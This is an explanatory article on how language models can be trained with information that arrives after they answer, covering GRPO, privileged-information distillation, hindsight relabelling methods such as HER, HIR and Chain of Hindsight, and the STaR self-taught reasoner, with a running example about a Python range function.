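# Training language models with information that arrives after they answer: relabelling and self-improvement

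## What a model does not know when it answers, and how training can use it later

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first fit its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, to a vast body of writing, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and write code. This further training needs evidence about which answers were good. Much of the best evidence is later information, meaning anything relevant to an answer that becomes known only after the model has written it. For example, a program may crash when someone runs it, a user may complain, or a forecast may turn out wrong. Researchers have devised several ways to use later information in training, and they disagree about how much a model learns from it.

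In an example adapted from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes one that uses `list(range(1, n + 1))`, which includes n because Python's `range` stops just before its second number. The user then replies, "Don't include n," so the right code for this user was `list(range(1, n))`. The request left this open, and people usually read "from 1 to n" as including n. More careful thought would not have helped the model, because only the user knew that n should be left out.

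### Writing token by token, and two ways to change it

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a rule for choosing the next step is called a policy, and researchers also call a language model a policy.

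A model's parameters stay fixed in ordinary use. The model will usually correct its function after the complaint about n, because the complaint is now part of the text it continues. But the next conversation starts from the same probabilities as before, because only training changes them.

In supervised fine-tuning, someone supplies a request and an answer, and the training program raises the probability of each token in the answer, given the tokens before it. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so it is about 0.7 for a token given 50 per cent and 4.6 for one given 1 per cent. Developers use this method to turn a program that continues text into an assistant. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook, points out that without this training a model may respond to a question with more questions of the same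 kind.

Reinforcement learning needs no text to copy. The model produces a complete attempt of its own, a rollout, and a test or grader gives the finished attempt a single score, the outcome reward, often 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, builds the main family of methods on one line:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(token | request, earlier tokens)

Here θ is the set of parameters, Δθ is the change that training makes to them, and π is the policy. The term ∇ log π is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would make that token more likely. The advantage A measures how much better the attempt did than the model usually does on that request. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero leaves its probability unchanged.

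Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, estimates the usual reward for a request by having the model attempt it several times. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of its group. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training makes a clumsy line in the successful attempt more likely and a good line in a failed attempt less likely.

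The original GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43 here, which makes the advantages roughly 1.73 and −0.58. Lambert explains that this division biases training toward requests on which nearly all attempts got the same score, but that these include the hard requests where a lone success is most valuable. Hübotter and colleagues leave the division out.

If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This could easily happen with the numbers function. If the tests require n to be left out and the model interprets the request in the usual way each time, all four scores are 0.

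Fine-tuning has no such gap. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains that fine-tuning computes a loss at every token, while reinforcement learning gets one number, often binary, at the end of a rollout that may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the guide to a software library for this kind of training, puts the yield at roughly one bit per attempt. For a pass-or-fail test, one bit is the maximum. A test that the model passes a quarter of the time yields about 0.8 bits per attempt, and a test it always fails yields none. These counts do not determine how well a method works in practice, and the 2026 essay starts from the premise that reinforcement learning succeeds despite them.

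One reason to use reinforcement learning, even though its signal carries so little information, is that it is on-policy, meaning it trains on the current model's own attempts. Fine-tuning is usually off-policy, because its texts come from people or other models. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares off-policy learning to watching a chess grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions that a novice will rarely reach. The novice would do better with a teacher who graded each of the novice's own moves. For a language model, this grading means measuring how far the student's probabilities are from a teacher's at every token.

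The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which the *Definitions* appendix of Lambert's textbook gives as

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

with the sum running over all possible tokens i. Suppose there are only two. The student, P, gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the teacher, Q, gives them 0.5 and 0.5. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), which is 0.53 − 0.16, or 0.37. If student and teacher agreed exactly it would be zero. The order matters, since putting the teacher first gives 0.51. It matters in training too, according to *Overview of self-distillation and privileged information distillation*. Minimising the teacher-first version pushes the student to spread its probability over everything the teacher might write, whereas the student-first version lets it settle on one of the teacher's likelier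 options.

### From one bit to a worked solution

Later information ranges from a single bit to pages of explanation. For the numbers function it could take any of these forms, roughly from poorest to richest:

| Kind of later information | For the numbers function |
|---|---|
| One bit | The code fails a test. |
| A score | A reviewer gives the code 4 out of 10. |
| The right answer | For n = 5, the output should be 1, 2, 3, 4. |
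| An error message | The test expected four numbers and received five. |
| A user's reply | "Don't include n." |
| A real-world event | A schedule built with the function books one day too many. |
| A worked solution | The corrected code, with an explanation of where `range` stops. |

The table's order is approximate, since a long reply can hold more information than a terse solution, but the top and the middle of the table do differ. Hübotter and colleagues show an error message from a programming task that gives the type of error (a division by zero), the line where it happened and the input that caused it, whereas an outcome reward would have been only a 0.

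Users' replies are the most common kind of later information, and the messiest. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks whether water is wet, demands a yes or a no, receives a full sentence, and complains. Other users paste in the error they got from running the code, or ask for a different tone. These replies come without a label or a score, so their meaning depends on the rest of the conversation. Often the user doesn't reply at all. In one dataset used in the paper, about 6,000 of some 20,000 real conversations stopped after the model's first answer.

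Models do not always learn better from richer information. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, prepared six versions of the solution to each of 5,319 mathematics problems, from a bare answer averaging 13 tokens to a full record of the reasoning averaging 4,916. In their tests on a small model, including more reasoning did not consistently increase the gains. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, found that two of their models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned just as well from the answer alone as from the complete solution. Both scored less than 0.2 percentage points higher with the answer alone, but a smaller model scored 1.76 points lower.

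Whether the information fits the attempt may matter more. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared a pass-or-fail reward, a reference solution and a critique that went through the model's reasoning step by step. The critique beat the reference solution by 5.27 points and the reward by 16.11.

A developer can have the model grade the answer it has just written and use the grade as a score. This grade doesn't fit naturally in the table because it brings in no outside fact. It may still be useful, since spotting a mistake can be easier than avoiding one, but it would not reveal that this particular user wanted n left out.

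### Present in training, absent in use

Every kind of later information is available to the developer during training but not to the model when it answers a request. If the prompt had already included "Don't include n", the model would have written the right function the first time, but that reply did not exist yet. Training therefore has to use the information to improve answers that the model will give without it.

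Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, called this situation learning using privileged information. An ordinary learning program receives pairs (x, y), where x describes a case and y is the correct label. In the privileged setting, the program receives triplets (x, x*, y), where x* is available only during training. The goal in both settings is a rule that predicts y from x alone.

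In some of the classic examples, the extra information, x*, comes from after the moment of prediction. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of predicting a patient's condition three weeks after surgery, using only what doctors know before the operation. For past patients, x* is the hospital's record of complications during the operation and symptoms in the first week or two. Similarly, someone learning to forecast exchange rates from old market data also has the rates that followed each moment of prediction. In other examples, x* is a description. *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012), a set of slides on the 2009 paper, describes a program that learns to tell blurry handwritten 5s from 8s with the help of an expert's poetic descriptions, which the researchers turned into 21 numbers for qualities such as stability and aggressiveness.

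Vapnik and Izmailov argue that x* can help, even though the final rule cannot use it, because it leaves the classifier less to estimate from its training examples. A classifier that cannot sort those examples without errors has to estimate both the rule and how badly each example breaks it. If a teacher could supply the second set of numbers, the bound on the classifier's error would shrink in inverse proportion to the number of examples, rather than to its square root. In their illustration, 320 examples would then be as useful as 100,000. Real teachers do not have those numbers, but they can offer explanations from which the program can estimate them, and the gain depends on how easy that estimate is. The proof concerns simple classifiers, so the figure of 320 does not predict the gain for language models.

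Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, joined this idea to distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the probabilities of a large one. Their example is a classifier for biopsy images, with the oncologist's written report as x*. Generalised distillation, as they call the combined method, has three steps:

1. Train a teacher to predict the label y from the privileged description x*, here the report.
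2. Record the teacher's probabilities for each training case, such as 0.8 for cancer and 0.2 for healthy. A setting called the temperature makes these softer or sharper.
3. Train a student that sees only x, here the image, to match a blend of the true labels and the teacher's probabilities. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the teacher's share.

This is ordinary distillation when x* is the same as x and the teacher is the more flexible model, and Vapnik's setting when x* is a privileged description and the teacher is the simpler model. The teacher's probabilities help because a 0.8 probability of cancer gives more information about a case than the label "cancer" alone. But the student can inherit the teacher's failures, or in the paper's words, "whatever my teacher could not do, I will not do". Setting λ below 1 guards against this because the student still learns from the true labels.

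This applies directly to language models, where x is the request, x* is the later information, and the teacher gives probabilities for the next token. Tian and colleagues explicitly place self-distillation under Vapnik's framework. The main change is that one model can serve as both teacher and student, because a language model can take x* in its prompt.

However, when x* is specific to one case, a student without it can learn only an average over what the informed teachers would have done. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites work that attributes failures in mathematics to this limitation. In the numbers example, if most users want n included and a few do not, no amount of training will let the model tell from the request alone which kind of user is asking.

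### One reply, four uses

Four approaches would each do something different with "Don't include n."

- Hindsight relabelling would keep the model's answer and change the request, to one for all numbers from 1 up to and including n, so that the pair becomes a correct example for fine-tuning.
- Learning reasoning from known answers would show the model the corrected code, have it write a line of reasoning that leads there, and then train it to produce that reasoning and code from the original request.
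- Self-rewarding would make little or no use of the reply, since the model would write several versions of the function, score them itself, and train on its own preferences.
- Self-distillation would give the reply to a copy of the model, have that copy recompute the probability of each token in the original answer, and train the uninformed copy to match.

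## The case for changing the request: relabelling failed attempts as successes at something else

Hindsight relabelling began in robotics, where a learner can make thousands of attempts without succeeding once. If a robot earns a reward only when a puck stops in the right place, it learns nothing until that happens. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) compares this with a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. A standard algorithm would learn only that the shot failed. The paper's method also lets the robot learn that the same shot would have scored if the net had been slightly further to the right.

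For this to work, the policy must take the goal as an input. A goal-conditioned policy chooses its action from the current state s and a goal g, so one network can aim at many targets. The training program stores each step of an attempt as a record (s, g, a, r, s′): in state s, aiming at g, the robot took action a, received reward r and ended up in state s′. The reward is −1 at every step until the robot reaches the goal, and then 0. Hindsight Experience Replay keeps this record and adds a relabelled copy:

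(s, g, a, r, s′) → (s, g′, a, r′, s′)

Here g′ is a goal that the attempt did reach, and r′ is the reward for the same step with g′ as the goal. The swap is sound because the goal affects which action the robot picks but not what that action does. A puck slides equally far after a given push, wherever the robot was aiming. But the learning algorithm must be off-policy, because a robot aiming at g′ from the start might have acted differently.

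The paper's toy problem is a row of n bits. Every action flips one bit, and the agent has n moves to reach a random target pattern. Suppose the row starts at 0000 and the target is 1111. If the agent flips the first bit, the third, the first again and the second, it passes through 1000, 1010, 0010 and 0110, and earns −1 for each move. If the goal is relabelled as 0110, the same moves succeed and the last one earns 0. A standard algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each action, solved the problem only up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it easily solved 50 bits, which have about a quadrillion possible patterns. In a separate comparison in *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017), plain DQN could not learn even with 8 bits, while DQN with relabelling learned with both 8 and 16. The number of bits plain DQN can handle evidently depends on the implementation, but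 relabelling helped in both papers.

The simplest choice for g′ is the state in which the attempt ended. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried states from anywhere in the same attempt, states from anywhere in training, and states that the attempt reached after the step being relabelled. They tested these choices on three tasks for a simulated robot arm: pushing a box, sliding a puck to a spot beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. Without relabelling, their algorithm solved none of the tasks. With it, the arm solved all three almost perfectly, though on the sliding task this happened only with later states from the same attempt, using four or eight for each step. Using more than eight made the results worse, because too few records with the original goals remained.

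On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials. The simulator had always given it the exact position of the box, but the real robot had to estimate it from a camera. After the researchers retrained the policy with random errors of about a centimetre, it succeeded in all five.

The researchers describe the method as an implicit curriculum because early attempts reach only easy goals, and the goals reached by accident become harder as the policy improves. Relabelling also helped when only one goal mattered, and the arm learned faster when it trained on many goals than on that one alone. The case for relabelling depends on this kind of transfer, where practising goals the learner can already reach helps it reach new ones.

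### From positions to requests

Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* that Hindsight Experience Replay assumes a success-or-failure reward and a function that maps each state to the one goal it achieves. A puck fits this mapping, because wherever it stops, its coordinates are the goal it has reached. Household chores don't, because many different states count as "the dishes are washed" and one state can satisfy several goals at once. The paper's alternative is to learn from every step with respect to every goal. In a computer game with 512 goals, this slowed training by only 34 per cent compared with learning about a single goal. But it requires a finite list of goals, and no such list exists for the requests people make of language models.

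For a language model, a relabeller, either a person or another model, has to read the attempt and work out what request it fulfils. In the numbers example, the reply "Don't include n" shows that the code included n when the user wanted it left out. The relabeller can therefore write a request that the code does fulfil, such as "Write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 up to and including n." The model then trains on the new request with the code unchanged.

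The new pair is a correct example for any user. However, the model could probably write this function already, and the pair no longer contains the ambiguous request that caused the failure. If other attempts leave n out, the relabeller can pair them with "up to but not including n", and the model may learn to distinguish the two requests better. But it won't learn from either pair which function to write when someone asks for the numbers "from 1 to n".

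### Hindsight Instruction Relabeling

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, introduced what they believed was the first use of hindsight relabelling on language models. They treat the instruction as the goal, the question and the text so far as the state, and the next token as the action. Their method, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, repeats three steps:

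1. The model answers questions from the training set under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". It samples at temperature 1, so its attempts vary.
2. A script compares each final answer with the answer key. A right answer keeps its instruction, and a wrong one gets "Generate a wrong answer to this problem" instead.
3. The model trains on the relabelled attempts by supervised fine-tuning.

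The method allows finer instructions. For example, if a reward model could score the answers, the new instruction might ask for an answer that ranks at about 75 per cent. The experiments used only the two instructions above.

These instructions are much less informative than a robot's substitute goal. A puck that misses still shows how to reach the place where it stopped, but an answer with the label "wrong" shows only one way to be wrong. In the numbers example, the method would file the inclusive code under wrong answers, although most users would want it. Failures can help here only if the model learns how the two instructions differ, so the researchers added a contrastive term to the training loss. For a batch of answers o, each with its own question q and instruction p, the term is

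L = −Σᵢ log [ P(oᵢ | qᵢ, pᵢ) / Σₖ P(oᵢ | qₖ, pₖ) ]

The fraction is an answer's probability under its own question and instruction, divided by the sum of its probabilities under every question-instruction pair in the batch. If the batch has two pairs and the answer has a probability of 0.02 under both, the fraction is one half and the loss is 0.69. If its probability under the other pair falls to 0.01, the fraction rises to two thirds and the loss drops to 0.41. The term therefore discourages the model from giving the same answer whatever the instruction.

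An entropy term, weighted at 0.001 against 1 for the contrastive term, keeps the model's probabilities spread out so that it continues to produce varied attempts. The researchers also relabel parts of answers, which turns one attempt into several training examples. They pick a random point in an answer, choose the instruction according to how the rest turned out, and train the model to continue from that point.

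They tested the method on 12 reasoning tasks from BigBench, a large collection of tests for language models. The model was FLAN-T5-large, which has under a billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and shows two tasks separately. In these two, several people swap coloured balls and the model must work out who ends up with which ball.

| Training | All 12 tasks | Five people swapping | Seven people swapping | Other ten tasks |
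|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 30.0 |
| PPO | 34.7 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 39.5 |
| Correct attempts only | 56.2 | 15.6 | 10.0 | 64.9 |
| Hindsight Instruction Relabeling | 67.7 | 61.2 | 42.6 | 70.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the right answers | 64.1 | 17.0 | 13.4 | 73.9 |

The most useful comparison is with training on correct attempts only, because it isolates the effect of using the failures. Relabelling them added 11.5 points on average, but more than half of that came from the two swapping tasks, and the gain on the other ten was about 6 points. The comparison with fine-tuning shows the same pattern. Fine-tuning used more information (the right answers themselves instead of a verdict on each attempt) and beat relabelling by 3 points on those ten tasks. On the swapping tasks, every method except relabelling scored below random guessing (20 per cent with five options and about 14 per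 cent with seven). Relabelling clearly helped there, but the average overstates its benefit on the other tasks.

The 33-point gap over Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is weaker evidence, because a better PPO run might have closed much of it. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Here it received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried 16 combinations of settings on one task and used the best for all 12 tasks, and they describe the outcome as "still not quite satisfactory". On two tasks PPO did worse than no training. Its listed settings also allowed only two layers of the model to change, a restriction not listed for the other methods.

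The method also depends heavily on parts that have little to do with relabelling. One is label smoothing, which trains the model to give each recorded token a probability of about 0.8 instead of 1. When the researchers removed it, the score on a logic task with three objects fell from 91.7 to 23.3, below the untrained model's 33.3. Removing the entropy term cut the same score to 48.3, and removing the relabelling of partial answers cut it to 75.0. Label smoothing and the entropy term probably matter so much because they counteract the overconfidence that a model develops when it trains repeatedly on its own outputs. The researchers used the same settings when training on correct attempts only, so the comparison with that method is still fair. But they report no run without the contrastive term, which should matter most for learning from wrong answers.

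### Keeping the bad answer beside the good one

A developer can show the model a bad answer together with a better one, instead of giving the bad answer its own instruction. In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) built training texts that contain a question, the word "Bad" followed by a poor answer, and the word "Good" followed by a better one. Other versions used longer phrases, such as "you are an unhelpful assistant". The researchers generated all this wording from templates, based on which answer people had preferred, so the model never saw an evaluator's comments.

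The model learns to predict the answers but not the feedback phrases, and the bad answer is already in its context when it predicts the good one. The two are often so similar that the model could predict the good answer well just by copying from the bad one, so the training program hides up to 5 per cent of the earlier tokens at random. After training, the prompt contains only the cue for a good answer.

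The researchers tested this mainly on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and had 75 people compare summaries of Reddit posts. On average across accuracy, coherence and coverage, the raters preferred Chain of Hindsight to reinforcement learning from human feedback in 45.3 per cent of comparisons, preferred the latter in 30.8 per cent, and judged the rest ties. The lead was smallest on accuracy, at 38.7 to 31.8 per cent. The raters also preferred Chain of Hindsight to fine-tuning on preferred answers alone, by 44.0 to 28.2 per cent.

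The most informative comparison was with conditional fine-tuning, a simpler method that puts the feedback before a single answer. Chain of Hindsight beat it 42.3 to 29.6. Since both methods learn from bad answers, this suggests that training on the two answers together teaches the model more than training on each with its own label.

Conditional fine-tuning produces a feedback-conditioned policy, which gives the probability of an answer given both the request and the feedback that the answer will receive. Hindsight Instruction Relabeling does much the same, with "correct" and "wrong" as the feedback. In principle the feedback could be anything a user might write, but some feedback can also be read as an instruction. In the numbers example, the model would see the request, then "Don't include n", then the code that includes n, because the user was complaining about that code. If "Don't include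 n" were an instruction, the correct code would leave n out. The training format must therefore mark the feedback clearly as a reaction to the answer, and when the model is in use, the developer has to replace the complaint with a favourable reaction.

### Agents, and models that write the new request

Interest in relabelling has revived with agents, language models that carry out long tasks by acting and reading the results. An agent that fails may still have done much of its work correctly. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) describes an agent that compares seven suppliers and finds one just above the price limit. The agent has missed the user's target but made a good price comparison, and another language model can read the record and write a request that this comparison fulfils.

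*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called Hindsight Supervised Learning. An agent with 1 billion parameters attempts tasks in a simulated house, and a 70-billion-parameter model lists every goal the agent achieved, even when the agent also completed its assigned task. In one case, the agent had to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet but put a mug in the fridge instead, so the attempt became a demonstration of putting a mug in a fridge. The larger model also marks which actions contributed to the new goal, and the agent is trained only on those, so it doesn't learn to wander around the room before picking up the mug. Fine-tuning combines these relabelled attempts with demonstrations from the original dataset.

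The agent's success rate in rooms it had not seen in training rose from 78.4 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning to 97.8 per cent (from 75.9 to 96.3 averaged over three runs). The gain was smaller in an online shopping test, where the score rose from 63.8 to 67.0, because each attempt there can achieve only one goal, which leaves less to relabel.

Some of the improvement in the house came just from having a large model label the data. An earlier method, which used the same model to prepare a fixed set of labelled attempts, reached 91.8 per cent. But the large model completed only 20.9 per cent of the tasks when it acted as the agent, whereas 90 per cent of its new goals were correct when the researchers checked 200 by hand. This supports their premise that recognising what an attempt achieved is easier than achieving it.

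Li and colleagues also tried the method closest to Hindsight Experience Replay, in which the large model relabels only failed attempts and only with the last goal achieved. With 800 demonstrations, this beat ordinary fine-tuning in unfamiliar rooms, by 67.9 per cent to 55.2. With the full set of more than 3,200, it did worse than fine-tuning, by 70.2 per cent to 78.4. The researchers think it improved so little because a better agent fails less often, which leaves fewer failures to relabel. The full method avoids this problem because it also collects the smaller goals achieved within successful attempts.

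Ding's system processes a stored collection of failures in four stages. The first classifies each failure and discards hopeless ones, such as attempts in which the agent invented its observations. The second extracts what the agent actually found or did. In the third, one model writes a request that fits these facts and another, from a different developer, checks it, with up to three tries. The fourth formats the accepted pairs for training. Three human annotators checked samples of these pairs and judged 97.1 per cent valid for web tasks and 96.0 per cent for tool use. The share of false web requests was 5.9 per cent with one judge and 2.9 per cent with two. However, a fallback can admit a request on the first judge's score alone.

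The system produced 2,144 new training pairs from 3,000 failed web attempts for about three dollars. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on successful attempts completed 17.8 per cent of 200 new web tasks. When it was trained on the relabelled failures as well, it completed 26.5 per cent, about 17 more tasks, and its score on a tool-use test rose from 61.2 to 72.6. Attempts that ran out of steps or broke a constraint were the most useful. Attempts that ended in a tool error were the least useful, presumably because a crash leaves little to relabel. Two further rounds with new failures added only 1.4 and 0.3 points.

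Relabelling can also help when every attempt in a group fails and GRPO learns nothing. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to robots whose policies take camera images and a written instruction as input. When most of a group fails, another model watches a video of one failure and describes what the robot did. It then scores the whole group with that description as the new instruction, so some attempts succeed, others fail, and the advantages are no longer all zero. On a physical robot that began with no successes at its task, this method reached a success rate of 56 per cent after 160 attempts, compared with 22 per cent for GRPO alone.

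Xu and colleagues also adapted Hindsight Instruction Relabeling to one of their simulated tests, where it reached 1.5 per cent, compared with 22.8 per cent for GRPO. This result may not apply to question answering, but it shows that relabelling cannot always replace reinforcement learning.

### False requests and easy requests

The argument assumes that the attempt fulfils its new request. Li and colleagues found a case where the agent cooled a tomato in a fridge but did not leave it there, and the relabeller credited it with putting a cool tomato in the fridge. Training on such an example teaches the agent to stop too early. To prevent such errors, Xu and colleagues let their relabeller answer "Nothing" when the robot has touched no object and "unsure" when a video is unclear. Removing either option slowed learning.

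Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, ran the agent again on the rewritten task, and roughly half of the failures became successes. They used the results to build a library of written advice, without changing the model's parameters. A successful rerun shows that the agent can do the rewritten task, but not that the original attempt had done it.

The evidence conflicts on how much it matters that the new request matches the attempt. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions among groups of attempts at closing a microwave, and changed nothing else, success fell from 94 per cent to zero. Yet when Ding gave the failed web attempts random requests, the model still scored 20.4 per cent, compared with 17.8 for training on successes alone. Nearly a third of the method's total gain appeared without any correct relabelling. Part of the benefit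 may come from extra practice at operating websites, which helps whatever the request.

Even when every request is true, relabelling changes the mix of tasks, because an agent fulfils easy requests by accident far more often than hard ones. In the simulated house, putting away two objects was about as common a task as putting away one in the original demonstrations, but half as common in the relabelled data. Examining an object under a lamp made up less than 5 per cent of the relabelled tasks. After training with 800 demonstrations, the agent was perfect at putting away one object but succeeded at only about 55 per cent of the lamp tasks.

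Li and colleagues try to correct this by giving each example a weight that determines how often it is sampled. If an attempt has T actions, of which m contributed to the new goal, its weight is (m/T)^0.8 × m. An attempt with eight useful actions out of ten gets a weight of about 6.7, and one with three out of three gets 3. This favours longer tasks, but it cannot supply examples of a task that the agent never completes by accident, and the skew described above still remained. Ding's results are more encouraging on the range of tasks. The collection with relabelled requests covered 14 of 18 task types, compared with 11 for the successes alone.

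A relabelled request can also describe accurately what the model did but be one that nobody would want fulfilled. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some accidental achievements outside a benchmark will be worthless or harmful, and suggest filtering them out. Other researchers have relabelled requests to limit the harm that bad training data does.

### Luck and skill

Suppose that a model can choose between a safe action, which always earns the verdict "good", and a risky one, which earns "excellent" one time in ten and "bad" otherwise. In its training data it chose each half the time. A feedback-conditioned policy learns how often each action preceded each verdict:

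P(action | verdict) ∝ P(action) × P(verdict | action)

For "excellent", this gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the risky action and 0.5 × 0 = 0 for the safe one. So when someone asks the model for an excellent result, it always takes the risk, and nine times out of ten the result is bad. If "bad" is worth 0 and "good" is worth 1, the gamble makes sense only if "excellent" is worth more than 10. The policy can't take this into account, because it has learned what preceded excellent results, not what usually follows the risky action.

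*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) develops this objection to methods such as the Decision Transformer, a network that chooses actions to match a specified total reward. Its example has one action that always gives a reward of 1 and two whose rewards depend on chance. A policy that conditions on a high reward fails here even with infinite data, because more data only makes its estimate of which actions preceded high rewards more exact. The paper also shows that such policies can reliably achieve only goals that do not depend on chance in the environment.

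How far this objection applies to language models depends on where the feedback comes from. It has little force against the BigBench experiments, because the same answer always gets the same mark from an answer key. Users can react differently to the same answer, so when a request is ambiguous, the reaction is a matter of luck from the model's point of view. Suppose nine in ten users want the numbers function to include n and call the inclusive code "good", while the tenth is so pleased to get the exclusive version without having to explain that they call it "excellent". A model that aims for "excellent" will then write the version that nine in ten users don't want.

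One remedy is to request only a "good or better" outcome. The risky action achieves this with probability 0.05 and the safe one with probability 0.5, so a policy conditioned on it takes the risk about 9 per cent of the time. Training again on attempts from this new policy would cut the odds of taking the risk by another factor of ten. This works when the risk is a bad one, but it treats "good" and "excellent" as equal, so the policy would also avoid risks worth taking.

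Labelling each attempt with the average result of its action, instead of its own result, would be more accurate. The risky action then gets a low label even when it succeeds. But a user's request usually occurs only once, so a developer would have to pool similar conversations or train a model to predict the average.

Reinforcement learning does this averaging during training, because the nine failures lower the probability of the risky action while the one success raises it. Xu and colleagues keep this advantage by scoring every attempt in the group, including the failures, on the new instruction. But this requires reinforcement learning again, and Zhang and colleagues had turned to relabelling largely to avoid its complexity.

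## The case for learning reasoning from known answers: self-taught reasoners and their successors

Another approach keeps the request and uses the right answer to find better reasoning, whereas relabelling keeps the model's answer and changes the request. This approach suits the many question sets that have answers but no worked solutions. Models usually do better on such questions if they write a rationale before the final answer. In 2022, the two usual ways to get rationales were paying people to write thousands of them, which was expensive, and putting a few examples in the prompt. Prompting was cheap but generally worked less well than fine-tuning a model on a large set of answers alone.

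Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had the model write its own rationales and used the answer key to choose among them. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner or STaR, starts with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with answers, and about ten example rationales. It then repeats these steps:

1. The model reads the example rationales and a question, then writes a rationale and an answer.
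2. A script compares the answer with the key, keeps the attempt if they match and discards it otherwise.
3. For each question that the model got wrong, the prompt now includes the right answer as a hint, and the model writes a new rationale. The script again keeps only attempts that end in the right answer.
4. The training program removes the hints and fine-tunes the original pretrained model on everything the script kept.
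5. The newly trained model returns to step 1, until accuracy stops improving.

Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original model, to limit overfitting. The latest model serves only to write the next set of rationales.

### Filter and hint

STaR uses the right answer in two ways. In step 2, the model writes rationales without seeing the answer, which is used only to filter them. In step 3, the model sees the answer as a hint, which changes what it writes. For multiple-choice questions, the prompt marks the right option with the word "CORRECT". In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, "grocery cart" is marked, and the rationale explains that a cart is the most sensible place for groceries. The researchers call this step rationalisation, because the model then trains on the rationale as if it had never seen the hint.

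The filter relies on the assumption that rationales leading to right answers are better than those leading to wrong ones. It provides no training signal from a question the model always gets wrong, just as GRPO provides none when every attempt in a group fails. The hint is meant to help with these questions, since explaining a known answer is often easier than finding it.

In the numbers example, the known answer is `list(range(1, n))`, and a test checks that n = 5 gives 1, 2, 3, 4. In most of its rationales, the model would interpret "from 1 to n" as including n, and its code would fail the test. But it might occasionally write `range(1, n)` in the mistaken belief that the range includes n, when Python stops at n - 1. That code produces the list this user wanted and passes the test, so the filter keeps the mistaken rationale.

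The hint gives the model `list(range(1, n))`, which it has to justify. It might write that the user wants only the numbers below n, which matches the code but has no support in the request. Fine-tuning on this rationale with the hint removed then teaches the model to leave n out whenever someone asks for the numbers "from 1 to n", which most users don't want. Both steps would work much better if the request had said "up to but not including n", because a rationale could then derive the answer from the request. The method therefore suits mathematics problems and precisely specified code better than requests that depend on a user's unstated wishes.

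### Where the hint helped

The researchers tested STaR on GPT-J, which the Chain of Hindsight experiments also used. The scores are now dated, but the differences between the methods are still informative. CommonsenseQA contains everyday questions with five options each, and GSM8K contains school math word problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
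|---|---|---|
| None, with example rationales in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalisation | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalisation | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR came close to the 73.0 per cent scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is thirty times larger. In a third task, GPT-J added two numbers of up to five digits, writing out each column and each carried digit. STaR reached 89.5 per cent after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3 per cent for a model trained on 10,000 sums without the written working.

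Most of STaR's advantage over fine-tuning on answers came from the filter. Rationalisation added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA and only 0.6 on GSM8K, where the run with rationalisation also lasted ten rounds longer. In arithmetic, it mainly sped up learning. The untrained model got less than 1 per cent of two-digit sums right, so at first almost nothing passed the filter. With rationalisation, accuracy on these sums rose to 32 per cent after one round. The model also learned sums of several lengths at once, whereas without rationalisation it generally had to master one length before it made progress on the next.

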